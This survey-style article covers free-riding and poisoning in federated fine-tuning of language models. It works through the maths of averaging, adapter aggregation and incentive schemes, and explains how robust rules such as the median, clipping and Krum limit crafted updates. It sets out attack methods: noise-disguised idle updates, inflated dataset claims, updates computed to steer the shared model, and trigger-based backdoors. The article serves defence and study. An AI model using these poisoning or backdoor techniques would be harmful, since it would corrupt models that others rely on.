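# Free-riding and poisoning of shared weights in federated training of language models

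## How a language model is trained jointly, and where a participant can cheat

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. The parties send changes to the model's weights to a coordinating server, which combines them into a shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with phones in mind. Text typed on a phone is excellent for training a keyboard to predict the next word, but people don't want to upload much of it, such as passwords and private messages. Hospitals and banks have since adopted federated learning for similar reasons.

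Federated training is designed so that the server cannot see anyone's data. The server therefore has few ways to check that a party trained on honest data, or trained at all. This lets a free-rider take the shared model without doing the training it claims to do, and lets a poisoner send changes that damage or steer the model. Researchers have studied both mostly on image classifiers and other small models. There is less evidence from language models, and very little of it concerns free-riders.

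### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, tested on image classifiers and small language models. It runs in rounds. The server picks some participants (most papers call them clients) and sends them the current weights of the common model. Each participant trains the model on its own data, often for several passes, and sends the result back. The server then takes a mean, in which a participant with more training examples counts for more:

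$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the weights that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all participants in the round. Since all participants started from the same weights $w_t$, the server can get the same result by averaging the differences $w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ and adding that average to $w_t$. Each difference is a participant's update. Some papers call it a pseudo-gradient, because it combines many local training steps but the server treats it as a single gradient.

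Suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 records, and a single shared weight starts at 2.0. Local training moves the weight to 3.0 at the first hospital, 2.2 at the second and 1.9 at the third. The new shared value is the average weighted by record count, 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.10. Training a real model repeats this calculation for every weight.

Now suppose the third hospital does no training and returns 2.0. The common value is then 2.16, whereas the other two hospitals would have reached 2.40 without it. The idle hospital's claimed 600 records hold the model close to its previous value. Under the basic procedure, the server cannot verify that number because it never sees the records.

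Averaging the weights of neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of two models did better on the full training set than either model alone if both had started from the same random weights, but it was bad if they had started from different ones. Federated averaging relies on this finding by starting every round with all participants holding the same model.

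### Adapters, and an error in averaging them

Sending every weight back and forth is impractical for a large language model. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that most participants lack the hardware to train such a model from scratch, so the field concentrates on fine-tuning an existing model, mostly with methods that train only a small part of it.

The best known of these is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0 + BA$. Participants train and send only $B$ and $A$, which form the adapter. If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $p$ columns, full training updates $mp$ numbers, while an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(m+p)$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across the whole of GPT-2, a small model, a rank-4 adapter cuts the trainable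 parameters from 124.44 million to 0.41 million (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024, *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*).

The obvious way to federate adapters is to average all the $B$s, average all the $A$s, and send out the two averages. But the model's behaviour depends on the product, and the product of two averages is in general different from the average of the products:

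$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i B_i\Big)\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i\Big) \neq \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_i B_i A_i$$

For example, suppose the factors are single numbers, and one participant sends $B = 1, A = 1$ while another sends $B = -1, A = -1$. Both products are 1, so both participants want the same change to the model. But the averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0 and the change disappears. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, use a less extreme example, (2, 0.5) and (1.5, 2/3). Both products are 1, but the product of the averaged factors is about 1.02. This happens because a product does not determine its factors. Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *RBLA+* that for any invertible matrix $G$, the pair $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ yields the same update as $B$ and $A$.

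Total cancellation is an extreme case, because participants start each round from the same factors and usually don't drift that far apart. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, work out what is left. Write participant $i$'s factors as $B + \Delta B_i$ and $A + \Delta A_i$ and multiply out:

$$BA + \Delta B_i A + B\,\Delta A_i + \Delta B_i\,\Delta A_i$$

Averaging the factors separately handles the first three terms correctly, so the whole error comes from the last one. The error tends to grow as participants take more local steps and as their data differ more.

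Singhal and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by averaging the factors separately, using Llama-3.2 3B, a small language model, with three participants and eight tests of commonsense reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on pooled data scored 86.37% on average, while averaging the factors separately scored 83.57%. When the server computed the error and added it back into the frozen weights, the score rose to 85.99%, so most of the gap came from the averaging and little from federated training itself. The conditions were about as favourable as possible, since all three participants were honest, held random slices of the same dataset, and merged their work only once.

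The server could avoid the error by averaging the products directly, but a sum of $K$ products of rank $r$ can have rank up to $Kr$, which is too high for an adapter of the original size. Freezing $A$ and training only $B$ also removes the error, though it scored just 77.35% in the same experiment. Other schemes alternate between the two factors from round to round, or rotate each participant's factors to align them before averaging.

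The mismatch also makes cheats harder to identify. A server that compares adapters factor by factor would place (1, 1) and (-1, -1) far apart and might flag one as an outlier, even though the two participants did identical work.

### Three settings

How much a participant can gain by cheating, and who could notice, depends on who takes part. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes federations of a few organisations ("cross-silo") from federations of phones and similar devices ("cross-device"). In a newer setting, the permissionless run, anyone on the internet can join without approval, and validators score the updates participants submit.

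| | A few institutions | Millions of devices | Permissionless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Each institution holds its own records | Each device holds its user's data | Typically no one in particular; the text is public |
| Who sees the updates | The server, unless cryptography hides them | The server, unless cryptography hides them | Validators, and often anyone who looks |
| Who receives the model | Often the participants alone | Every user of the product | All participants, and often the public |

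Institutional federations are small. Avent and colleagues put them at 2 to 100 participants, and Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, at fewer than about a hundred. With so few participants, a cheat's update has a substantial effect on the mean, and because the same institutions usually take part in every round, the cheat has many chances to submit one. Free-riding is also most rewarding in these federations. The participants may be business competitors, and Avent and colleagues describe the worry that a rival will contribute little and receive the same model.

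When the participants are phones, a population of a million to ten billion might supply 50 to 5,000 for any one round, and a given phone will probably take part at most once. One bad phone has little effect, so an attacker needs a great many of them. Free-riding to obtain the model makes little sense, since a phone that never trains still gets the improved keyboard with the next release.

Permissionless runs again give participants a motive to cheat, though in a different form, because the reward is often money. Avent and colleagues discuss only a forerunner of these runs, in which code on a blockchain would average the updates and no single company would run the server. They note that data on such platforms is public by default, so they suggest hiding the individual updates and encrypting the finished model so that only participants can read it.

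### Free-riding and poisoning

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to describe free-riding as an attack. Their free-rider has no data and makes up updates to get either a reward or access to the final model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, define the attack by the same aim and consider it most dangerous when data is scarce and the model is commercially valuable.

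The simplest way to free-ride is to return the common model unchanged, which is an update of zero and easy for a server to spot. A more careful free-rider adds a little random noise. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists a third method, in which the free-rider subtracts the previous common model from the current one and submits the difference. This looks like real training because it is the result of everyone else's training in the previous round. A free-rider can also do a very small amount of work. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates one that copies a handful of examples repeatedly until its dataset looks as large as the others'.

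A poisoner wants to change the model, and Avent and colleagues distinguish two ways to do it. In data poisoning, the cheat runs the training as instructed but on examples it has altered, for instance by swapping labels. In update poisoning, it ignores the training procedure and puts whatever numbers it likes in the update. Update poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, because altered data affects the shared model only through the update. It is less clear whether altered data can achieve everything a handwritten update can, and Avent and colleagues conjecture that it cannot.

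Some poisoners want to make the model worse across the board, while others want to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so testing its average accuracy won't reveal the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues expect language models to take more skill to poison, because text consists of discrete symbols and the models are complex.

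The two kinds of cheating overlap in their effects. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) classes free-riding as an attack on the model's availability, because the random updates free-riders send to hide their idleness lower the model's quality. For example, if the idle third hospital disguises itself by returning 2.5 instead of 2.0, the common weight becomes 2.46 instead of the 2.10 that honest work would have produced, even though the hospital meant no harm. The same survey describes free-riders who inflate their updates to claim a bigger share of a reward, and inflating updates is also a standard technique in poisoning. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* reports that training usually converges with free-riders present, although the common model is still worse.

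A participant's aim is a good basis for defining free-riding and poisoning, but it is hard to use in practice to tell them apart. The server receives a list of numbers, and a saboteur could send the same list as a participant who has no data and submits random numbers.

### Secure aggregation and heterogeneity

Updates can leak the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that represents text as a bag of words, where the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation addresses this with cryptography that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the original protocol, as *OLYMPIA* (2023) explains it, each pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose the three hospitals scale their updates by their share of the records, giving +0.10, +0.06 and -0.06.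 The first and second agree on a mask of 7, the first and third on -3, and the second and third on 5. The server then receives 4.10, -1.94 and -2.06, which are meaningless individually but add up to the correct 0.10. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range of integers and work with remainders, so that a masked number cannot be used to infer the update. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each participant shares masks with only a few neighbours, which reduces the server's overhead from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ participants. Secure aggregation also hides cheating, because a server that sees only 0.10 cannot detect that one update was zero or that another was enormous. Avent and colleagues call this a basic conflict between privacy and defence.

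Cheats are also harder to detect when honest participants hold different kinds of data, which is called heterogeneity. Avent and colleagues note that some participants have far more data than others, some see topics or labels that others never meet, and some would answer the same question differently, such as when rating the tone of a sentence. Jiang and colleagues add that participants may be tuning the model for different tasks, such as translation and question answering, and they judge large language models to be more sensitive to uneven data than the smaller models of earlier work. Honest updates then point in different directions. In the hospital example, the first hospital moved the weight by +1.0 while the others moved it by +0.2 and -0.1, and a server that discarded outliers would lose the update from the one hospital whose patients were unusual. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and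 colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, warn that poisoners can exploit this variation, because a skewed update attracts less suspicion when many honest ones are also skewed.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Some of what is known about these attacks comes from proofs. Fraboni and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a federation with free-riders still converges to the model that the honest participants would have produced. A proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including attacks nobody has tried, but real training may not meet those conditions. Robust aggregation, for example, replaces the mean with a rule such as a median that limits the influence of outliers. Avent and colleagues argue that its guarantees often rest on assumptions that real training breaks, and they cite experiments in which several such rules did little to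 stop poisoning.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated federations. A researcher splits a dataset into parts, runs all the participants on one machine, and makes some of them cheat. Because the researcher knows who cheated, a simulation can measure precisely how much damage an attack does and how often a detector catches it. It can't show how common cheating is in real federations, because the researcher chooses how many participants cheat. In the *Data-Free Contribution Estimation* experiments, for example, the experimenters made one participant in five a free-rider. Avent and colleagues observe that few researchers have access to a working federation, and they ask researchers to state which features of the real setting a simulation captures and which it leaves out.

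Data from company-run systems such as Google's keyboard give realistic figures for how many devices exist, how many join a round, and therefore how many an attacker would have to control. But the company does not know who cheated, and its logs do not record a successful backdoor. Open training runs that pay for updates involve strangers with a real motive to cheat, using methods that no experimenter designed. These runs have no control group, so it is hard to tell how the model would have turned out without the cheating.

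Participants in image-classifier experiments usually send all the weights of a small network, whereas those in language-model federations mostly send adapters. Averaging adapters on the server introduces an error even when everyone is honest, and a defence that works on full weights may not work on adapters.

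## Theory: what a free-rider gains and what it costs the others

A free-rider that wants the finished model has a reason not to spoil it. Where the convergence proof by Fraboni and colleagues applies, the free-rider can skip the training and still get the model, and the main effect on the honest participants is that they have to do more rounds of training.

### An idle participant slows training

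Fraboni and colleagues call a participant that returns the common model unchanged a plain free-rider. Take ten participants with equal amounts of data, three of them idle. Write $w_t$ for the common model and $h_t$ for the mean of the seven models that come back trained. The server's average is then

$$w_{t+1} = 0.7\,h_t + 0.3\,w_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{t+1} - w_t = 0.7\,(h_t - w_t)$$

The bracket on the right is the step that the seven would have taken without the idlers. The common model takes 70% of that step, in the same direction. A lower learning rate at the server would have the same effect, and a server that knew about the three idlers could restore the full step by dividing by 0.7.

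Idle participants don't change where training ends up either. Honest training stops where $h_t = w_t$, and 70% of a zero step is still zero. To estimate the delay, Fraboni and colleagues treat each participant's loss as a simple bowl, so that a round of local training shrinks the distance to the bottom by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 0.5. If all participants were honest, the gap would halve every round, but with three of ten idle, 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65 of it remains after each round. Closing 99% of the gap then takes 11 rounds instead of 7, so the seven honest participants do over 50% more work. If nine in ten participants were idle, it would take 90 rounds.

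Fraboni and colleagues tested this with five honest participants joined by one, five or 45 free-riders. Most of their models were image classifiers, but one was a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare. With one or five free-riders, the Shakespeare model trained a little more slowly but ended up about as good as without them. With 45, the training loss was still far from converging when training ended. Accuracy was still within the range of the honest runs, because on this task it levels off early in training.

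The proof assumes that federated averaging converges and that a bowl shape approximates the loss well, and both assumptions matter for larger models. The guarantee also holds only "in expectation", meaning that the difference averages to zero over many runs, but any single run may end somewhere else. The loss of a large language model has many low points, and a slower path could lead to a different one.

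A delay also produces a worse model if the number of rounds is fixed. *FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated fine-tuning of language models, uses only 15 rounds. If each round with all participants honest closed a tenth of the remaining gap, 21% of the gap would be left after 15 rounds, compared with 34% if three in ten participants were idle.

With adapters, even the direction shifts slightly. If the server averages the two factors separately, the idlers scale the average change in each factor by 0.7, and the new product is

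$$BA + 0.7\,(\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A) + 0.49\,\Delta B\,\Delta A$$

The last term shrinks more than the others. It is small when local training is short, so the slowed step remains a good approximation.

### False claims about dataset size

The figure of 0.7 applies when each free-rider claims as much data as every other participant. In general, the common model moves by a fraction $1 - M_K/N$ of the honest step, where $M_K$ is the number of examples the free-riders claim and $N$ is the total all participants claim. The free-riders choose $M_K$ themselves, and the server cannot check it, as *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) also notes.

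Suppose the seven honest participants have 100 records each. If the three idlers claim 300 each, the step falls to 700/1,600, or 44% of the honest one. If they claim 1,000 each, it falls to 19%. A single idler among ten could do as much harm by claiming 386 records as three that claim 100 each. Three idlers that claim one record each leave 99.6% of the step intact. A free-rider that only wants a good model should therefore claim as few records as it can. A federation that grants access or payment according to dataset size gives it a reason to claim more.

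A participant that does train can also lie about how much data it has, which pulls the model towards its own data instead of holding the model back as a free-rider's lie does. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 participants, one of which claimed three times as much data as it had. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell by 2.6 to 3.8 points, depending on the training algorithm.

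The server could ignore declared sizes and count everyone equally, but this can lower average accuracy. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), plain averaging on heart-disease records reached an average accuracy of 70.9% when hospitals were weighted equally and 74.3% when they were weighted by size. The worst-served hospital did better under equal weighting, at 66.6% against 63.0%.

### Disguise by noise

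Fraboni and colleagues also analysed a free-rider that uses random noise to hide that it has done no training. It can choose a plausible amount of noise without any data. In their experiments, it measured how widely the weights changed between the first two common models, used noise of that size, and reduced the noise over the rounds.

Noise with a mean of zero does not move the destination, but it makes the common model wobble around it. If the noise has standard deviation $\varphi$ and each round leaves a share $s$ of the gap, the added variance settles at

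$$\frac{(M_K/N)^2}{1 - s^2}\,\varphi^2$$

For one free-rider among ten equal participants, with honest training that halves the gap, $s$ is 0.55 and the wobble has a standard deviation of 0.12$\varphi$. If the free-rider claims 386 records instead of 100, the standard deviation rises to 0.39$\varphi$. Several free-riders with independent noise do less harm than one with the same total claim, because their noise partly cancels. If the honest participants' own randomness fades as training goes on and the free-rider reduces its noise to match, the wobble disappears in the limit.

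### Why contributions can collapse

So far the number of idlers was given. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, asked how many participants would choose to be idle. In their model a participant's payoff is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of the data it collects:

$$u_i = a - c_i m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of records that participant $i$ contributes, and $c_i$ is its cost per record. With convenient constants, one of their formulas for accuracy is $a(m) = 1 - 2/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of records used to train the model. Suppose each record costs 0.001, so ten records cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth.

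A participant working alone then collects 100 records, because the next one would cost more than it adds in accuracy. Its accuracy is 80%, and subtracting the collection cost of 0.1 leaves a net payoff of 0.7.

Suppose three such participants pool their data and all receive the same model. If each still contributes 100 records, accuracy is 88.5% and each has a payoff of 0.785. But a participant that contributes nothing still receives a model trained on the other two's 200 records, with 85.9% accuracy. With no collection cost, its payoff is 0.859, so it stops contributing. The other two have the same incentive, and contributions fall until the total is back at 100 records, where the benefit of one more record again just equals its cost to whoever supplies it. If one participant has a slightly lower collection cost than the rest, it ends up supplying all the data. Karimireddy and colleagues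 prove in general that the federation collects no more data than its lowest-cost member would have collected alone, and they call this catastrophic free-riding.

Economists call this a public-good problem. One participant's use of the model leaves just as much for the others, and nobody can be kept from using it, so each prefers that someone else supply the data. Karimireddy and colleagues propose making access depend on contribution. A participant that brings up to 100 records, its solo amount, gets a model trained only on its own data. For each additional record, the server raises the accuracy of the model it gives the participant by slightly more than the record's cost, until the participant gets the model trained on all the data. In the example, each participant stops at about 223 records.

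| Arrangement for three participants | Records contributed | Accuracy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100 each, not pooled | 80.0% | 0.700 each |
| Everyone gets the same model | 100 from one, 0 from two | 80.0% | 0.700 for one, 0.800 for two |
| Binding deal with the highest total payoff | 69 each | 86.1% | 0.792 each |
| Accuracy tied to contribution | 223 each | 92.3% | 0.700 each |

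The mechanism yields by far the best model, but leaves the participants exactly as well off as if they had not cooperated. Their combined payoff is even lower than under free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the server uses the whole gain from cooperation to extract more data, and that the benefit goes to the people who use the model. That suits a regulator who wants safer self-driving cars, their running example. Three companies that could choose their own rules would prefer the deal at 69 records.

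The mechanism looks better when a problem is too expensive for anyone to tackle alone. At a cost of 0.05 per record, a lone participant would lose money by collecting any number of records, so it collects none, and pooling with free access for all doesn't help. Under the mechanism, three participants could contribute about 14 records each, reach 69% accuracy and just break even. But if two of them contribute nothing, the third has no reason to contribute either.

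All this requires the server to measure what each participant contributed. In the theoretical model, participants hand over real records and the server counts them. In federated learning the data stays with the participants, so a free-rider of the kind Fraboni and colleagues describe would claim 223 records, send noise and receive the full model. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that private data would require some way to verify it.

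They also assume that all records are equally useful. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) drops that assumption. For example, two clinics may both need a model that recognises two diseases. Each clinic sees a different one of the diseases in 98% of its patients and the other in 2%. One record from each clinic is usually enough. If one clinic free-rides, the other needs about 50 records on average before its rare disease turns up. Neither clinic can contribute fewer records and still get the model it needs, so this wasteful outcome is stable. In other cases, no set of fixed contributions is stable.

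One proposed solution is for a planner to find a low-cost way to divide the work and pay each participant exactly what its records cost. Heterogeneous data can also discourage free-riding, because a participant with unusual data cannot rely on others to supply similar records. If it free-rides, it gets a model that performs poorly on its own cases.

### Competitors who gain from a worse model

Karimireddy's participants don't care how good a model the others get. Competing firms do. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, give each participant a payoff that rises with the others' errors and falls with its own:

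$$R_i = (\text{average error of the others}) - \lambda_i \times (\text{own error})$$

The number $\lambda_i$ measures how much more a participant cares about its own model than about harming the rest. In the basic version, each participant tries to estimate an average from private samples, sends its estimate to the server, and gets back the mean of all estimates. A participant may add noise to the estimate it sends. Because it knows the noise, it can remove the noise's effect from the mean it receives, while the others are left with the error. More noise is therefore always better for the sender, as long as others still use the mean. Dorner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium with finite manipulation exists, so cooperation breaks down.

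In this model, adding noise to an average is equivalent, up to a point, to computing it from fewer samples. A free-rider that secretly holds back half its data to save effort can therefore send updates statistically similar to those of a rival that poisons the average with a moderate amount of noise.

The remedy is a fine. The server charges participant $i$ an amount proportional to the squared distance between its update $m_i$ and the mean update $\bar m$, and divides the money among the others:

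$$p_i = C\,\lVert m_i - \bar m\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} C\,\lVert m_j - \bar m\rVert^2$$

Honesty is an equilibrium once $C$ exceeds $1/((N-1)^2-1)$, which is 1/3 for three participants and 1/80 for ten. If everyone is honest, the payments average out to zero. The proof assumes that participants value money and model quality on one scale, that they draw their data from a common pool, and that each acts alone. Dorner and colleagues warn that a large enough group of colluding participants could shift the mean and so reduce its own fines.

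The three hospitals from the earlier example show what goes wrong when the data differ. Their honest updates were +1.0, +0.2 and -0.1, with an unweighted mean of 0.37. With $C = 1$, the first hospital pays 0.28 for having unusual patients, and nearly all of it goes to the second. If the third hospital does no work and sends 0, it receives 0.04 instead of paying 0.003, because 0 is nearer the middle than its honest update, so a fine that deters sabotage can also reward a participant for doing no work. The theorem does not cover this case because it excludes participants that ignore their data and send a fixed value.

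Participants with unusual data also have a motive to exaggerate, even if they intend no harm. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses this motive. If the first hospital reports +2.9 instead of +1.0, the plain mean becomes +1.0, the value it wanted for its own patients.

For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result under stricter assumptions. The loss must have a single bowl-shaped minimum, participants must use fresh data in each round, and cheats must fix their noise levels in advance. They then tried the fine on two tasks that break these assumptions, recognising handwritten characters and judging the sentiment of tweets. The tweet task used a small classifier on top of BERT, an early language model whose weights stayed frozen. With a large enough fine, the most profitable amount of noise was close to zero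 in both tasks. The tweet task needed larger fines because noise did more damage there, and honest participants also paid more.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

In Karimireddy's analysis, a participant with no data has no model, but anyone can now download a capable language model for free. Suppose that a free model scores 75% on the task in the worked example. Collecting 100 records alone gives a payoff of only 0.7, so a participant would do better to use the free model. Under free access for all, nobody contributes anything. Under the mechanism, the most that the server can require of each participant falls from 223 records to about 158, because beyond that they would prefer the free model. If the free model scores 80%, participants would prefer it even to the best possible deal in the table, which is worth 0.792 each.

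The example is crude, since real fine-tuning starts from the free model and adds to it. But the base model clearly matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned 26 open models in simulated federations, and the instruction-tuned ones averaged between 11% and 62% on medical questions. Four ways of combining updates scored between 23% and 25% when tried on a single base model. These comparisons are all between federated models, so they don't measure how much joining a federation adds. Joining should be worth most where the private data, such as hospital notes, covers things that public text lacks, and a free-rider also has the most to gain there.

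Withholding the good model from those who contribute little is even harder. In Karimireddy's scheme, the server receives the data once and hands out models at the end. In federated averaging, participants need the current shared model in every round, so one that leaves just before the last round already has a nearly finished model. When the participants train adapters, each already holds the frozen base model, and the shared adapter is a small file that any recipient can pass on. The server could send suspected free-riders a degraded version, but an honest participant who was wrongly suspected would then train from a worse starting point and send back worse updates.

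Dorner and colleagues propose something close to this for federations that don't want to handle money. The further a participant's update lies from the mean, the more noise the server adds to the model it sends back. While trying to formalise their first proof with a language model's help, they found a gap. A participant that relies entirely on its own data isn't harmed by a noisy model from the server, so it can sabotage the others without hurting itself. The corrected theorem assumes that every participant puts some weight on the common model, which may not be true of a firm with a strong open model and decent data of its own.

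The remaining option is to pay participants according to the updates they send. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) tested a reward rule on adapters for language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one of the few incentive experiments on models of this kind. The server keeps only the sign of each number in an update. It pays a participant based on how often its signs match a peer's on the same weights, minus how often they match on randomly mismatched weights. An update of zeros or random numbers matches equally often in both comparisons, so it earns nothing.

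Across four subject areas, honest updates earned rewards between 0.21 and 0.45, zeros and random noise earned about 0, and updates with every sign reversed earned about -0.4. The conditions were favorable, with data split at random into equal shares, and the guarantee requires an honest majority. Participants that resubmitted one of their own updates from a few rounds earlier earned less than honest ones but more than zero. Resubmitting takes almost no computation, unlike training, so honest training is worthwhile only if the extra reward exceeds its cost.

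*WinFLoRA* (2026) rewards participants with influence instead of money. Participants add noise to their adapters to protect their privacy, and the server gives less noisy adapters more weight in the shared model. The extra weight appeals to a participant that wants the model to fit its own data, but is of no use to a free-rider that has no data and only wants a copy. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) paid strangers according to the measured value of their updates. Money appeals to almost anyone, including people who have no interest in the model and lose nothing if their made-up updates make it worse.

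## Theory: how far a minority can move the average, and what robust rules guarantee

A participant that returns the shared model unchanged can only slow training down, but one that sends arbitrary numbers can move the model anywhere. Suppose ten participants count equally and nine send an update of 1. If the tenth sends -19, the updates add up to -10 and their mean is -1. The model then moves as far as the other nine intended, but in the opposite direction.

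Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that the same attack works against any weighted average. To make the server's result equal to $U$, the attacker sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i<n}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i$$

where $V_i$ is participant $i$'s update and $\lambda_i$ its weight in the average. With ten equal weights and a target of -1, this gives 10 × (-1) - 9 = -19. The attacker must know the other updates to hit its target exactly, but a rough guess is enough for sabotage. If the honest updates had averaged 1.2 instead of 1, the result would still have been -0.82.

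Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", a term from older research on unreliable computers. The term covers broken machines as well as malicious people, and the proofs below hold for both.

### Rules that limit outliers

The server can replace the mean with the median. In the example, it sorts the ten numbers and takes the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, which is 1. It can also use a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes the -19 and one of the 1s, which again gives 1. An update to a real model contains many numbers, so the server applies either rule to each weight separately, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes.

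Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones. With a threshold $C$, the server replaces an update $x$ with

$$\text{clip}_C(x) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)x$$

and then takes the mean. A threshold of 2 turns -19 into -2 and leaves the honest updates alone, so the mean is 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would shorten the honest updates too, and the mean would drop to 0.4. Clipping limits what one participant can add to the mean to $C/n$ per round, where $n$ is the number of participants, but an attacker can push in the same direction every round.

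Choosing the threshold in advance is also hard. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves that clipping at a fixed threshold before applying a robust rule removes the rule's guarantee. If every honest participant sends about 100 and the threshold is 2, the output cannot exceed 2, however closely the honest participants agree. The paper instead sets the threshold from the updates themselves. If up to $f$ of the $n$ participants may be malicious, the server rounds $2(f/n)(n-f)$ down to a whole number and shortens that many of the longest updates to the length of the next longest. With one possible attacker among ten, it shortens one update, and -19 becomes -1.

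Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks out one participant's entire update and discards the rest. The server first measures the squared distance from each update to every other. For each update it adds up only the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances, which gives the update's score. It then uses the update with the lowest score. With five participants, of which one may be malicious, each score covers the two nearest neighbours:

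| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.41 |
| -19 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 792.04 |

Krum selects 1.0, which is close to the honest mean of 1.1.

Counting only near neighbours protects against collusion. Suppose the server chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Five honest participants send 1, one attacker sends -95, and a second sends -15, which is the mean of all seven updates. The total for an honest update is 9,472, mostly because of the distance to -95, while the total for -15 is 7,680, so the server would choose -15. Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours, so an honest update scores 0 and -15 scores 768, and the server would choose an honest update.

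### What the rules guarantee

When all honest participants send the same number, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum recover it exactly. When the honest updates differ, attackers can exploit the differences. Suppose six honest participants send 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.0, and four attackers send -19. The median is then 0.65, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops four values from each end. Both results stay within the range of the honest updates, but the attackers have pulled them towards its low end. If five of the ten participants are attackers, the median falls halfway between -19 and the lowest honest value, so the attackers control it.

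Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express this as a single number, $\kappa$. A rule $F$ has robustness $\kappa$ if, for any updates and any set $S$ of $n-f$ honest participants,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

The left side is the squared error relative to the honest mean $\bar{x}_S$. The sum on the right, divided by the number of honest participants, is the variance of their updates. So the definition limits the squared error to a multiple of that variance.

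| Rule | Result for nine 1s and one -19 | Malicious share it tolerates | $\kappa$, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | -1 | None | No finite value |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | 0.7 | None, by this definition | No finite value |
| Median | 1 | Below one half | $\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | Below one half | $\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ |
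| Krum | 1 | Below one half | $1+\frac{f}{n-2f}$ |
| Lower limit for any rule | – | Below one half | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ |

The lower limit on $\kappa$ rises quickly with the number of attackers. Among ten participants, it is 0.125 for one attacker, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. The trimmed mean comes close to the limit when there are few attackers. The median and Krum do not, because both discard most of what the honest participants send, which keeps their $\kappa$ near 1 even when there are no attackers.

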